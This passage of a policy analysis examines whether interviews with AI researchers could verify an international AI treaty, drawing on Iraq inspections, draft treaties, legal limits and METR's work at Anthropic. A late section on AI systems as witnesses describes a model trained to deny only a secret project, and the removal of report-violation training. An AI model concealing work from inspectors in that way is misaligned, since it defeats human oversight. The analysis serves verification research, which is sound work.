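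Some of the research is closer to an inspector's situation, including several studies of strategic use of evidence with police interviewers. Brennen and Magnussen also describe experienced American officers whose accuracy improved from barely above chance to around 90% after eight hours' training in judging the details of statements. However, the officers were judging statements that others had recorded, and much of the evidence for that method comes from a single laboratory. Less is known about liars who prepare for a particular technique, and Mac Giolla and Luke list such countermeasures among the important practical questions that lack research.

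Work on intelligence interviewing deals most directly with frightened witnesses. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* assumes that people want both to cooperate and to protect themselves, and that the same information can serve one aim and damage the other. For example, someone might help the police by describing a drug gang but risk the gang's revenge. Experimenters now try to reproduce this conflict by giving volunteers reasons both to cooperate and to hold back.

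Under this approach, an interview is good if the inspector finds out what the scientist can safely say and whether any of it can be checked. He does not have to decide whether the scientist is honest.

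## Proposals and present practice for questioning AI staff

Good questions help only if an agreement lets inspectors ask the right people under suitable conditions. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed interviewing AI staff to check whether countries are complying with an agreement on AI. Most give the idea a paragraph or less. They differ on whether the interviewee's government may listen, the issue that caused UNMOVIC the most trouble in Baghdad.

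### What the proposals would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs, monitor nearly all AI chips, and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Under Article IX, a division of the treaty's technical body would develop methods for checking the research ban, which "could include" interviews with people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the division would coordinate them. Member states would have to assist, but Article IX does not oblige any researcher to attend an interview or answer questions.

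The number of interviews looks manageable. Scher and colleagues added up 2,708 contributors to six AI models and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Having two officials spend half a day a year with each of the 5,000 would take 5,000 working days, or about 25 full-time interviewers, not counting preparation and interpreting. But the draft also covers neighbouring fields. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing all of them would take fourteen times as many interviewers.

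In his 2026 catalogue of verification methods, Scher gives interviews the narrower purpose of finding out whether a researcher did restricted work after the ban took effect. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had to ask about events more than ten years old. An AI researcher could also describe work from before the ban without admitting an offence, because it was legal at the time. Scher informally ranks eight methods for dealing with secret projects by priority and puts interviews fourth, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. Interviews are attractive partly because governments could begin them without inventing anything.

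He also suggests using lie detectors as an extra layer of screening, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. How useful this would be depends on how many people the test flags. At the more sensitive setting in the National Research Council's example, it would flag about 800 of 5,000 innocent researchers, and someone would have to investigate them all.

An earlier proposal has stronger safeguards for the interviewee. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have international inspectors interview AI personnel in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. They expect governments could arrange this in less than a year. They also argue that technical methods can often check only narrow claims about a model, while an interviewer can ask whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment.

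*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats interviews as one of six layers of verification, alongside chip monitoring, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips, so interviewers might ask about hidden data centres or tampering with monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues think employees could accidentally reveal a violation, because people who agree to lie may struggle to do it convincingly. But Iraq's missile engineers lied convincingly, and the experiments on lie detection suggest that an interviewer without other evidence would often miss the lie. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews would be. A large project has many potential witnesses (OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4), but a government could give the forbidden part of the work to a small, carefully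 vetted group.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most sceptical account. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview anyone in a designated group and require those interviewed to tell the truth. The inspected government could still keep anyone who knew of a violation away from inspectors, or use only loyal people for secret work. Harack and colleagues think interviews could provide fairly high certainty when little is at stake, because a government would not go to such lengths. They expect governments to reject any interviews thorough enough to work when the stakes are high, for fear of losing secrets.

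If they are right, interviews would be weakest in the kind of treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, since it concerns a technology they think could cause human extinction. South Africa is a partial counterexample. Its government opened its nuclear weapons programme to questions despite the high stakes, but it had already decided to give the weapons up.

The table compares these terms with those of resolution 1441. A dash means that the passage on interviews does not set the term.

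| Text | Who asks | Who may listen | Where | Subject | Protection | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1441 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | No Iraqi observers, if the inspectors so choose | Inspectors' choice, in Iraq or abroad | Anything within the inspectors' mandates | Travel abroad with family | Inspectors report Iraqi interference to the Security Council |
| Article IX, Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese officials | The researcher's home state | – | Restricted research | Confidential reports; asylum under Article X for those who report violations | – |
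| 2026 catalogue, Scher | The treaty's verification authorities | The researcher's country of origin | – | Restricted research since the ban | – | – |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors | Privacy guaranteed | Neutral locations | Compliance with the treaty | Safety guarantees | – |
| Baker and colleagues | The verifying side, perhaps using citizens of third countries | – | – | Questions within a narrow, agreed scope | – | Could count as a sign of a violation |
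| Harack and colleagues | The verifying state | – | – | Compliance with the agreement | – | – |

### The return of the minder

Article IX says the researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct", which would bring back the government minder. Resolution 1441 let the inspectors decide whether Iraqi observers could attend, while Article IX appears to leave that decision to the government under inspection. "Oversee" could mean sitting in the room, watching a video link or reading a transcript. The difference would matter little to a researcher with something to reveal, because officials would learn what he had said in each case. The scientists who wanted to take home tapes of their IAEA interviews were in the same position.

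How much harm an observer does depends on who is breaking the agreement. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies, and academics working on their own. If a company is hiding research from its government, an observer from that government does no harm and may even help, since he also wants the truth. If the government is running the project, the observer works for the violator. Other countries also most need to ask the questions themselves in this second case, because a government that wants to catch its own companies can question their staff without a treaty.

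Article IX refers to the researcher's "home state", but Scher's later paper refers to the "country of origin". Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, so the later wording, taken literally, would let Chinese officials oversee the interview of a Chinese citizen who works for a company in California and has family in China. He might be afraid to speak even if he had nothing to hide from the United States. An agreement should name the state where the person works, though that would not help someone whose relatives live under another government.

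The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not resolve this. For Article IX, they point to the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, which does not specifically provide for interviews, as Nicoullaud pointed out in the dispute over Iran. Scher's later paper relies instead on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which clearly allows interviews, but with a government official present.

### Why a government would want an observer

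The case for an observer is stronger for AI researchers than it was for Iraqi scientists. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN, while the interviewers under Article IX would be officials of two rival powers, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own verification efforts alongside their existing intelligence services. Article X requires the treaty's technical body to give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. This seems hard to reconcile with Article IX, which calls for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. A researcher's name and answers would reach American and Chinese intelligence. Iran accused the IAEA of allowing this kind of disclosure.

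Officials can also use interviews to recruit researchers. The draft would have states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and its commentary suggests that states could also interview researchers and offer them money. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others may see such payments as rewarding people for defecting. Scher and Thiergart list interviews by international authorities alongside spies and leaks as ways to learn about secret AI projects. A government would have reason to worry about what else a rival's officials might ask or offer its best researchers in private interviews.

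The secrets are easy to take because, as Scher notes, the most valuable advances in algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge. An inspector who learns where a country stores its bombs cannot take them home, but one who asks why a company's training costs have fallen and gets an honest answer may be able to describe the method to his own country's engineers that evening. Answering could also violate the treaty that the inspection is meant to uphold, since Article VIII forbids states to share prohibited research.

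Governments could deal with some of these dangers without putting an official in the room. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers, and that the two sides could agree on a narrow scope for the questions. These interviewers would have less reason to steal secrets, although their employer would still receive their reports. The agreed scope should limit the topics but leave the wording to the interviewer, because the lying pairs in the restaurant experiment could be detected only by questions they had not expected.

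A recording could also replace an observer. A neutral body could keep it sealed and open it only if someone complained of misconduct. This would discourage the interviewer from offering bribes or asking for trade secrets, and the researcher's government would not normally hear the answers. But the researcher would have to trust the neutral body, and the government could invent a complaint to get the recording. To prevent this, the body would have to review the recording itself and disclose only any misconduct it found.

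Harack and colleagues describe a more restrictive arrangement for whistleblowers, in which everyone in a designated group regularly travels to a neutral facility and each person may pass on as little as a single yes or no. The facility would pool the answers before reporting them. An interviewer would learn almost no secrets this way, but could not ask where the forbidden work was going on, which is the detail an inspector could check.

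### Protection for those who say nothing is wrong

Article X bars states from dismissing, threatening, prosecuting or imprisoning people who report violations. It also voids their non-disclosure agreements for such reports and extends protection to relatives and close associates at risk. These protections are much broader than any in resolution 1441.

To qualify, a person must act in good faith and provide credible information about a violation or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. A researcher who used an interview to reveal a secret project would presumably qualify, but one who truthfully said he knew of none would not, even if his government disliked his answer. The condition resembles the one in the US Senate's bill for Iraqi scientists and has the same drawback of rewarding accusations but not honest denials. Scher and colleagues could correct this by protecting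 anyone who takes part in an interview, whatever he says.

The draft is also weak on what happens after an accusation. If a researcher named a building, inspectors could visit it only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. In Iraq, UNMOVIC could inspect any site without notice. A researcher in China or the United States would have to consider that he might take a serious risk to reveal a site inspectors would never see.

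### What "mandatory" could mean in law

Resolution 1441 required Iraq to allow interviews, but it did not require individual Iraqis to take part, and they could remain silent. An agreement on AI could go further by having each country pass a law requiring researchers to attend interviews, or to both attend and answer questions.

Compulsory attendance at interviews would be useful even if nobody had to speak. In Baghdad, a scientist who agreed to a private meeting drew attention to himself. If every senior researcher had to spend three hours alone with an interviewer each year, nobody could tell from the appointment who had wanted to talk. The interviewer would have to keep each researcher for the full three hours, even if the conversation ended after five minutes. Governments could make attendance a condition of working in fields close to the restricted research, much as they attach conditions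 to security clearances.

Compulsory answers are much harder to reconcile with the law. The draft treaty requires each state to penalise restricted research, so a researcher who admitted it would be confessing to an offence. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people withhold answers that could incriminate them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government could still compel such answers if it granted immunity by promising not to use them, or any evidence derived from them, against the witness. The authorities would therefore often have to choose between punishing a researcher and learning what he knew. For junior staff on a secret project, immunity would usually be the better choice, because their evidence could expose the people who ordered the work.

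The law is less clear when the questions come from another country. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a witness cannot refuse to answer merely because he fears prosecution abroad. But it left open whether the result would differ if several countries had similar laws against an international offence and the United States was collecting evidence for the others. An AI treaty that made the same research a crime in every member state might create that situation.

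Other legal systems set different limits on compelled answers. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. The judgment concerned the use of his answers at his criminal trial, so it leaves room for compulsory interviews used only to verify an agreement. China's criminal procedure law forbids forcing people to prove their own guilt, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators' relevant questions truthfully. If a treaty simply applied national law, an American researcher could therefore refuse questions that a Chinese researcher had to answer, and China would have good reason to object.

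Secrecy laws are a different obstacle, because a person can be punished under them for answering. Under American export rules, telling a foreigner about certain controlled technology counts as an export and may require a licence. Scher and colleagues cite these rules as a way to contain restricted research, but they could also apply to a researcher who explained his work to a Chinese interviewer. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to report suspected crimes, but only if they tell American officials or a lawyer. A Chinese researcher who mentioned a military project to an American could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, whether or not the project broke the treaty. Each country would have to change its law so that answers within the agreed topics counted as authorised disclosures. Otherwise, even an honest researcher's lawyer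 would probably tell him to say as little as possible.

Legal advice would also make refusals hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. Either approach is reasonable when a government blocks an interview, but much less so when a researcher exercises a constitutional right, since many innocent people would do the same. An agreement should record the two kinds of refusal separately.

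A private employer may want an observer too. Company lawyers often sit in when officials question staff, and they represent the company. An employee who knew that his managers were breaking the ban might fear the lawyer more than any government official. Article IX does not mention employers, so an interview without a state observer could still have a company minder.

### Powers in current and proposed AI laws

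Existing AI law puts most of its duties on companies. Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models, if necessary with access to their source code. Neither article lets the Commission summon an employee. Article 68 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows interviews, but only with people who consent. European legislators therefore had a precedent for an interview power, but in the comparable part of the AI Act they relied on written answers from the company. A company can have its lawyers check such answers and make them consistent before sending them.

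In the United States, members of Congress are considering the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An evaluator who works in the building can talk to staff every day and notice when a team disappears or changes what it works on. Inspectors in Iraq had similar conversations on site, which the IAEA found essential for learning who worked where. An evaluator's conversations with staff would also attract less attention than a formal summons. But an evaluator's presence alone would neither oblige employees to answer questions nor protect those who do.

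### METR's interviews at Anthropic

Outsiders already question AI staff by agreement with the companies. In the most detailed recent case, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

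METR held 15 interviews in eleven weeks, about as many as the 14 private ones UNMOVIC held in Iraq, but under quite different conditions. METR had no legal power to make anyone talk, so Anthropic could have refused any interview. But the company had chosen to let METR in, and METR could check what employees said against internal records.

METR used the records to estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It had more difficulty explaining the increase, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but described this judgement as substantially uncertain. Employees can help explain such an increase because they know how their work has changed, but they may not know how much faster they have become.

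METR had criticised Anthropic on this point a few months earlier. The company had surveyed its staff about their use of AI and cited the results in a risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such surveys accurately, which earlier METR research had shown. None of these problems involved lying, and inspectors who asked researchers how far a secret project had advanced could get equally unreliable answers from people trying to help.

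Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

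Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a method that doubles the pace of progress would be valuable to its competitors. But outsiders cannot check this reason without seeing the deleted passages. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that another expert might have read differently.

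METR disagreed with Anthropic in part, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of that report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access can thus still reach unwelcome conclusions, at least when the company has agreed in advance that the evaluator may publish them.

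METR has worked with other companies in a similar way. In an earlier review of Anthropic, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information, and METR had more editorial independence than in previous assessments. The four competitors were willing to share this information with the same outsider, presumably because they did not expect METR to build a rival model or pass the information on.

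Two rival governments would find it harder to agree on such an outsider. A neutral inspectorate could question researchers in both countries, see the sensitive evidence and report only whether it had found a violation. This would protect secrets better than interviews by American and Chinese officials. But Scher and colleagues believe that both powers would insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis. A government deciding whether to stop its own AI development would want more evidence than such a report would contain.

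### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may be unsure what they are allowed to say even when their company cooperates with an outside evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

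Part of the dispute concerned the evaluator METR. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably let an employee talk to an evaluator but forbid him to pass on certain documents or use certain channels. An employee may believe in good faith that his job allowed him to share what he did, especially if the rules are vague. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing the researchers for being candid without knowing what they told METR and what the company had authorised.

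Whoever was right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after such a dispute has reason to give an evaluator short, safe answers or to ask a manager first. He risks much less than an Iraqi scientist did, but has a similar motive to keep quiet about anything his superiors might not want him to discuss.

Companies could reduce this fear by settling the rules before the first interview. They could give each employee written permission to answer any question on the agreed topics, and take complaints about leaked secrets to the evaluator instead of the employee. Anthropic's right to redact METR's report could be a model, because a company that can remove secrets before publication has less need to control what its staff say in interviews. Redaction would not be enough if the evaluator worked for a rival government, since the evaluator would already have heard the secret.

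## What interviews could reveal about prohibited AI work

In Iraq, inspectors learned most from answers they could check against physical or written evidence, such as a buried bomb or a supplier's invoice. AI developers run their experiments on computers that log much of what happens, so inspectors could check many statements about AI work against those logs. Other questions would get only a denial or an opinion.

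### Questions whose answers inspectors can check

The table lists five questions whose answers inspectors could check. A repository stores a team's code and the history of changes to it. Autonomy tests measure how much an AI system can do without human help.

| Question | Records to compare the answer with | An innocent reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| What was this training run for? | Code, training data, tests of the finished model | The purpose changed along the way |
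| Who worked on it? | Payroll, access permissions, names attached to code changes | Some people helped informally |
| Which chips and repositories did it use? | Job logs, power readings, cloud computing bills | Jobs crashed and started again |
| Which autonomy tests did the team run? | Stored test results and the model's outputs | Nobody recorded an informal trial |
| Where did colleagues go when they left the team? | Payroll, the new employer, the colleagues themselves | The interviewee lost touch with them |

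Suppose an engineer says that his team used 512 H100 chips for ten days to adapt a model for drug discovery. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit this kind of specialised research, but it would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, the engineer's run would have used about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, less than half the 10²⁴ limit.

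The inspectors then look at the records. The data centre's power readings show that the 512 chips were under heavy load for thirty days, which would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ and make the run illegal. The payroll shows that two of the four colleagues he named have moved to a subsidiary that sells billing software. The test logs show that someone measured how long the model could write software unsupervised, and they contain nothing about drugs.

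None of this proves a violation. Someone else may have used the chips for the other twenty days, and people do change jobs. The inspectors could interview a second engineer separately and ask what the chips were used for that month, without first showing him the power readings. If he mentions another team's project, the job log should show it. If he says the chips sat idle after ten days, his account contradicts the power readings.

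An employee can also expose a false declaration without knowing that a secret project exists. Baker and colleagues suggest asking staff to check what their employer has declared about their own work. In a low-tech version, the company loads one computer with its training code and its account of how it divided its computing power. The employee reads the parts that concern him while representatives of both sides supervise from where they cannot see the screen. Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint of the files to check that the company showed him the same declaration it gave them. He then has to say only whether the declaration is correct. This protects the company's secrets well, but it fails if everyone who could spot the error is part of the deception.

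### Questions that invite a denial or an opinion

Inspectors could ask an engineer to list every job his team ran last month on more than 100 chips and say who approved each one. If the computing log contains a job he left out, inspectors could ask him about it. They would learn little by asking whether anyone at his company has done restricted research, because honest and dishonest engineers would both say no. Neither payroll nor computing records could confirm that answer, since nobody labels a job in the log as a violation.

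Asking whether a system counts as an autonomous agent raises a different problem, because two honest engineers could agree on the facts and still disagree about the answer. They might both accept logs showing that the system worked for nine hours, issued 400 commands and asked for human approval twice, payroll records showing that two people supervised it, and computing records showing that 40 copies ran at once. If an agreement defined an autonomous agent as one that works for more than four hours without human approval, inspectors could use the logs to settle the question.

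Similar disagreements have already arisen over how much AI speeds up research. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate at slightly less than a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. If an inspector had asked an Anthropic employee whether AI had doubled the pace of research, the employee could have answered yes or no in good faith.

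Better records do not always settle such questions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Self-reports are no more reliable. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their estimates were a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

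Inspectors can also lose the means to check an answer as AI improves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had begun passing most of its autonomy tests, so the tests no longer showed how capable a new model was. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An inspector who asked for the test results would have received accurate records but could not have judged the model's capabilities from them.

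### How many people inspectors would have to interview

Even good questions won't uncover a secret project if inspectors ask only people who don't know about it. Suppose a company has 500 technical staff, about as many as the 470 contributors that Scher and colleagues counted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. Suppose also that 15 of the 500 know of a secret project, and inspectors interview 50 at random. The first of the 15 has a 450 in 500 chance of not being picked. If he isn't picked, the next has a 449 in 499 chance, and so on. Multiplying the 15 fractions gives about a 20% chance that inspectors miss all 15, so they have about an 80% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows.

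Suppose that 15 of 500 people know about prohibited work and that inspectors interview a random 10% of the 500. Those who know will probably hide it, but assume that each has a 10% chance of making a detectable slip if interviewed, such as contradicting a record or a colleague. Each then has a 1% chance of both being interviewed and slipping, and the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is about 14%. If the inspectors interview all 500 people, that chance rises to about 79%.

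Innocent people also give suspicious answers. If 2% of them do, interviewing everyone at a company with a secret project produces about ten false alarms and an average of 1.5 real slips. A company without one would also produce about ten suspicious answers, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by three, so inspectors cannot tell from the total whether there is a project. They have to follow up each suspicious answer, even though only about 13% come from people who know of a project if one exists.

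However, inspectors could feasibly follow up on about eleven people. They could compare each person's account with their computing jobs, code changes and payroll history. The polygraph examiners in the National Research Council's example had no second test like this.

Choosing interviewees carefully helps more than adding random ones. Suppose inspectors know from access records that anyone in a secret project must be among the 100 people allowed to start large training runs. If they interview 50 of those people, the chance of at least one slip is about 54%, compared with 14% for 50 people chosen at random from the whole staff. They should also expect fewer than one false alarm. But the company may supply these records, and it could leave people out.

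### Coaching, shared stories and people missing from the list

These calculations assume that each person who knows slips or stays silent independently of the others, but people hiding a project together would prepare together. In the extreme case they all tell the same story, which either holds up for everyone or fails for everyone. The table uses invented probabilities of slipping to show how much this matters.

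| Situation in a company of 500 | Chance that 50 random interviews reach someone who knows | Chance of a slip in those 50 | Chance of a slip if inspectors interview everyone on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 know; each has a separate 10% chance of slipping | 80% | 14% | 79% |
| 5 know; each has a separate 10% chance | 41% | 5% | 41% |
| 3 know; each has a separate 10% chance | 27% | 3% | 27% |
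| 15 know and share a story with a 10% chance of failing | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| 15 know and share a story with a 50% chance of failing | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 15 know, but none is on the staff list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the people involved share a story, interviewing all 500 people is hardly better than interviewing 50, because each person who tells it repeats the same account. Better records help much more. If the inspectors obtain power readings the company did not expect them to have, the chance that the story fails might rise from 10% to 50%. Then 50 interviews would expose it 40% of the time, since reaching one person who tells the story is enough.

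Coaching can also make people who know about prohibited work less likely to give suspicious answers. If it reduces the chance from 10% to 2%, the same as for innocent staff, a suspicious answer no longer helps inspectors tell the two groups apart. Coached staff may even sound more credible than their innocent colleagues, who have not rehearsed and may forget what they did months earlier.

The most serious problem is the one in the last row, an incomplete staff list. An inspectorate could interview everyone on the list, find no contradictions, and still learn nothing about a project staffed by people who were left off it. Iraq's lists of chemical weapons specialists left out many people whom UNMOVIC already knew about. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a staff list with publications and social media, asking whether the number of people is normal for the work, and testing whether each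 person knows what someone in their job should know. The last check could expose an impostor whom the company sent in place of a real researcher. Employees on the list could also point out who was missing, which is another reason to ask where their former colleagues went.

### Staff who move between companies and countries

Few Iraqi weapons scientists could leave the country, and those still at work depended on the government that inspectors were investigating. AI researchers often change employers, and many work abroad. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year, one or two of the 15 people who know of a secret project will be working elsewhere within a year. Inspectors could question them without going through the old employer, and those who had moved abroad might have their new country's protection. But a project that chose its staff for loyalty would lose fewer people, and those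 who left would not know what happened afterwards.

Researchers may also leave a company for innocent reasons. If three experts in training methods disappear, colleagues can say that they joined a start-up, and often this will be true. Article IX of the draft treaty would let inspectors monitor where such researchers work. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from 1994, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying researchers who lose their jobs because of an AI ban could have a similar effect. It would also give officials a reason to stay in touch with them, and a researcher who suddenly stopped collecting his pay would be worth asking about.

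A project may also span several countries. The draft treaty considers a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The employee may not know who the final customer is, and the data centre's staff may see only that somebody has rented their chips. Interviewers in the three countries could each hear a truthful and unremarkable account, so somebody has to combine the answers.

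### Records that companies can copy or erase

The Iraqi colonel who burned weapons documents in 1995 took nearly two days. A system administrator can delete years of computer logs much faster, or change them without leaving physical evidence such as scorched pages. But repositories are easy to copy, so a former employee or a cloud provider may still have part of what a company thought it had destroyed.

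Scher suggests requiring companies to record their code in a ledger that inspectors can audit later. A company could, for example, send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of its logs every night without sending the logs themselves. If anyone later altered a line, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would make it hard for a company to change its records after learning what inspectors were interested in, as Iraq did with its figures for missile warheads. It would not help if the original entries were false or the company had left out a whole cluster of chips.

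Inspectors would want records that the company does not control, such as electricity meters and suppliers' invoices. They could also check whether the accounts they are given make sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. They also point out that documents are harder to forge when employees who know the truth might contradict them.

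AI could make people more important as sources by making forgery easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise, and concludes that intelligence services will need human sources more as a result. Inspectors might find that a forged log, even an internally consistent one, conflicts with what an engineer who was there remembers of a week when everything broke.

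### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do much of the work that inspectors would ask engineers about. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its Claude models write much of the code while engineers direct and review. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Even so, an engineer who reviews that much code will remember less about any piece of it than one who wrote it.

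More importantly, a secret project would need fewer people. If automation reduced the number who knew from 15 to three, the chance of exposing the project by interviewing all 500 staff would fall from 79% to about 27%, on the same assumptions. The three would probably be managers who had a strong interest in keeping the secret and expected inspectors to question them. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that a few executives or officials could gain control of advanced AI and might use it to seize power. Such a group would also be hard to expose through interviews.

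Some people would still see parts of the work. Baker and colleagues expect humans to remain as leaders, as overseers of AI systems, and as workers who build and maintain data centres. A hidden data centre also involves suppliers, security guards, and finance, procurement and legal staff. An electrician who may not know what a training run is can still say how much power a building uses and when the load went up. As AI takes over research, inspectors should put more of their questions to workers like these. Such interviews would be less useful for finding a project that needed only a few chips, because it would require no construction.

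Automating research also creates records, because AI systems work by processing text and their operators can store every instruction, command and result. Two human researchers can discuss an idea over lunch and leave no trace. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. Automated research could therefore be easier to verify than human research if it runs on chips that inspectors monitor. If it runs on hidden chips, it would be a worse problem than human research, because AI systems are easy to copy and nobody has to recruit or pay them.

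### AI systems as witnesses

Inspectors could use one AI system to search the records of another. Scher proposes that AI reviewers examine a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what is relevant to compliance, so that human inspectors do not see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer into overlooking a violation. Outsiders have some experience reconstructing what a company's AI agents did. METR has published a brief investigation of how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

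Inspectors could also question the AI system that did the research. It has no family to protect and does not get tired, so they could ask it the same thing in a thousand different ways. They could also measure how reliable its answers are by asking about declared projects whose records they already had and counting its mistakes, which was impossible with Iraqi scientists.

A language model questioned as a witness may be unable to describe its own work, because it does not normally retain information from earlier sessions unless someone has saved notes or trained it on them. The company could also present a different model, or train the right one to answer truthfully about everything except the secret project. The reliability test would then only make that model's denials more convincing. Matching denials from many copies of a model would not corroborate each other, because the copies are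 not independent witnesses.

Researchers are trying to detect a model's lies by reading its internal representations, the patterns of numbers with which it processes information. The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, favours this approach. Its paper *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) reports early signs that these methods hold up against attempts to defeat them, but calls for much more research. Even a perfect detector would show only whether the model was saying something it represented as false. A model that had worked on restricted code under a harmless project name could deny the violation without lying. Inspectors would also need access to the model's internals, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

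Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require automated AI engineers to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this training, but whoever did so would be another person who could tell inspectors about it. The requirement might therefore be useful even if the AI systems never reported anything.

For now, a denial from a system that the inspected party controls is almost useless as evidence, but inspectors could learn a good deal from a specific statement. If a model's answer is that it ran forty experiments in a particular repository on 12 March, inspectors can look for them. They should do this before drawing any conclusion, because language models sometimes produce false details that are just as precise.

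### A law-abiding company

What interviews can achieve depends on who, if anyone, is hiding prohibited work. Most companies would probably obey a ban. Scher informally guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Nearly all suspicious answers at a law-abiding company would be false alarms, so inspectors should respond to them by checking the company's records rather than making accusations.

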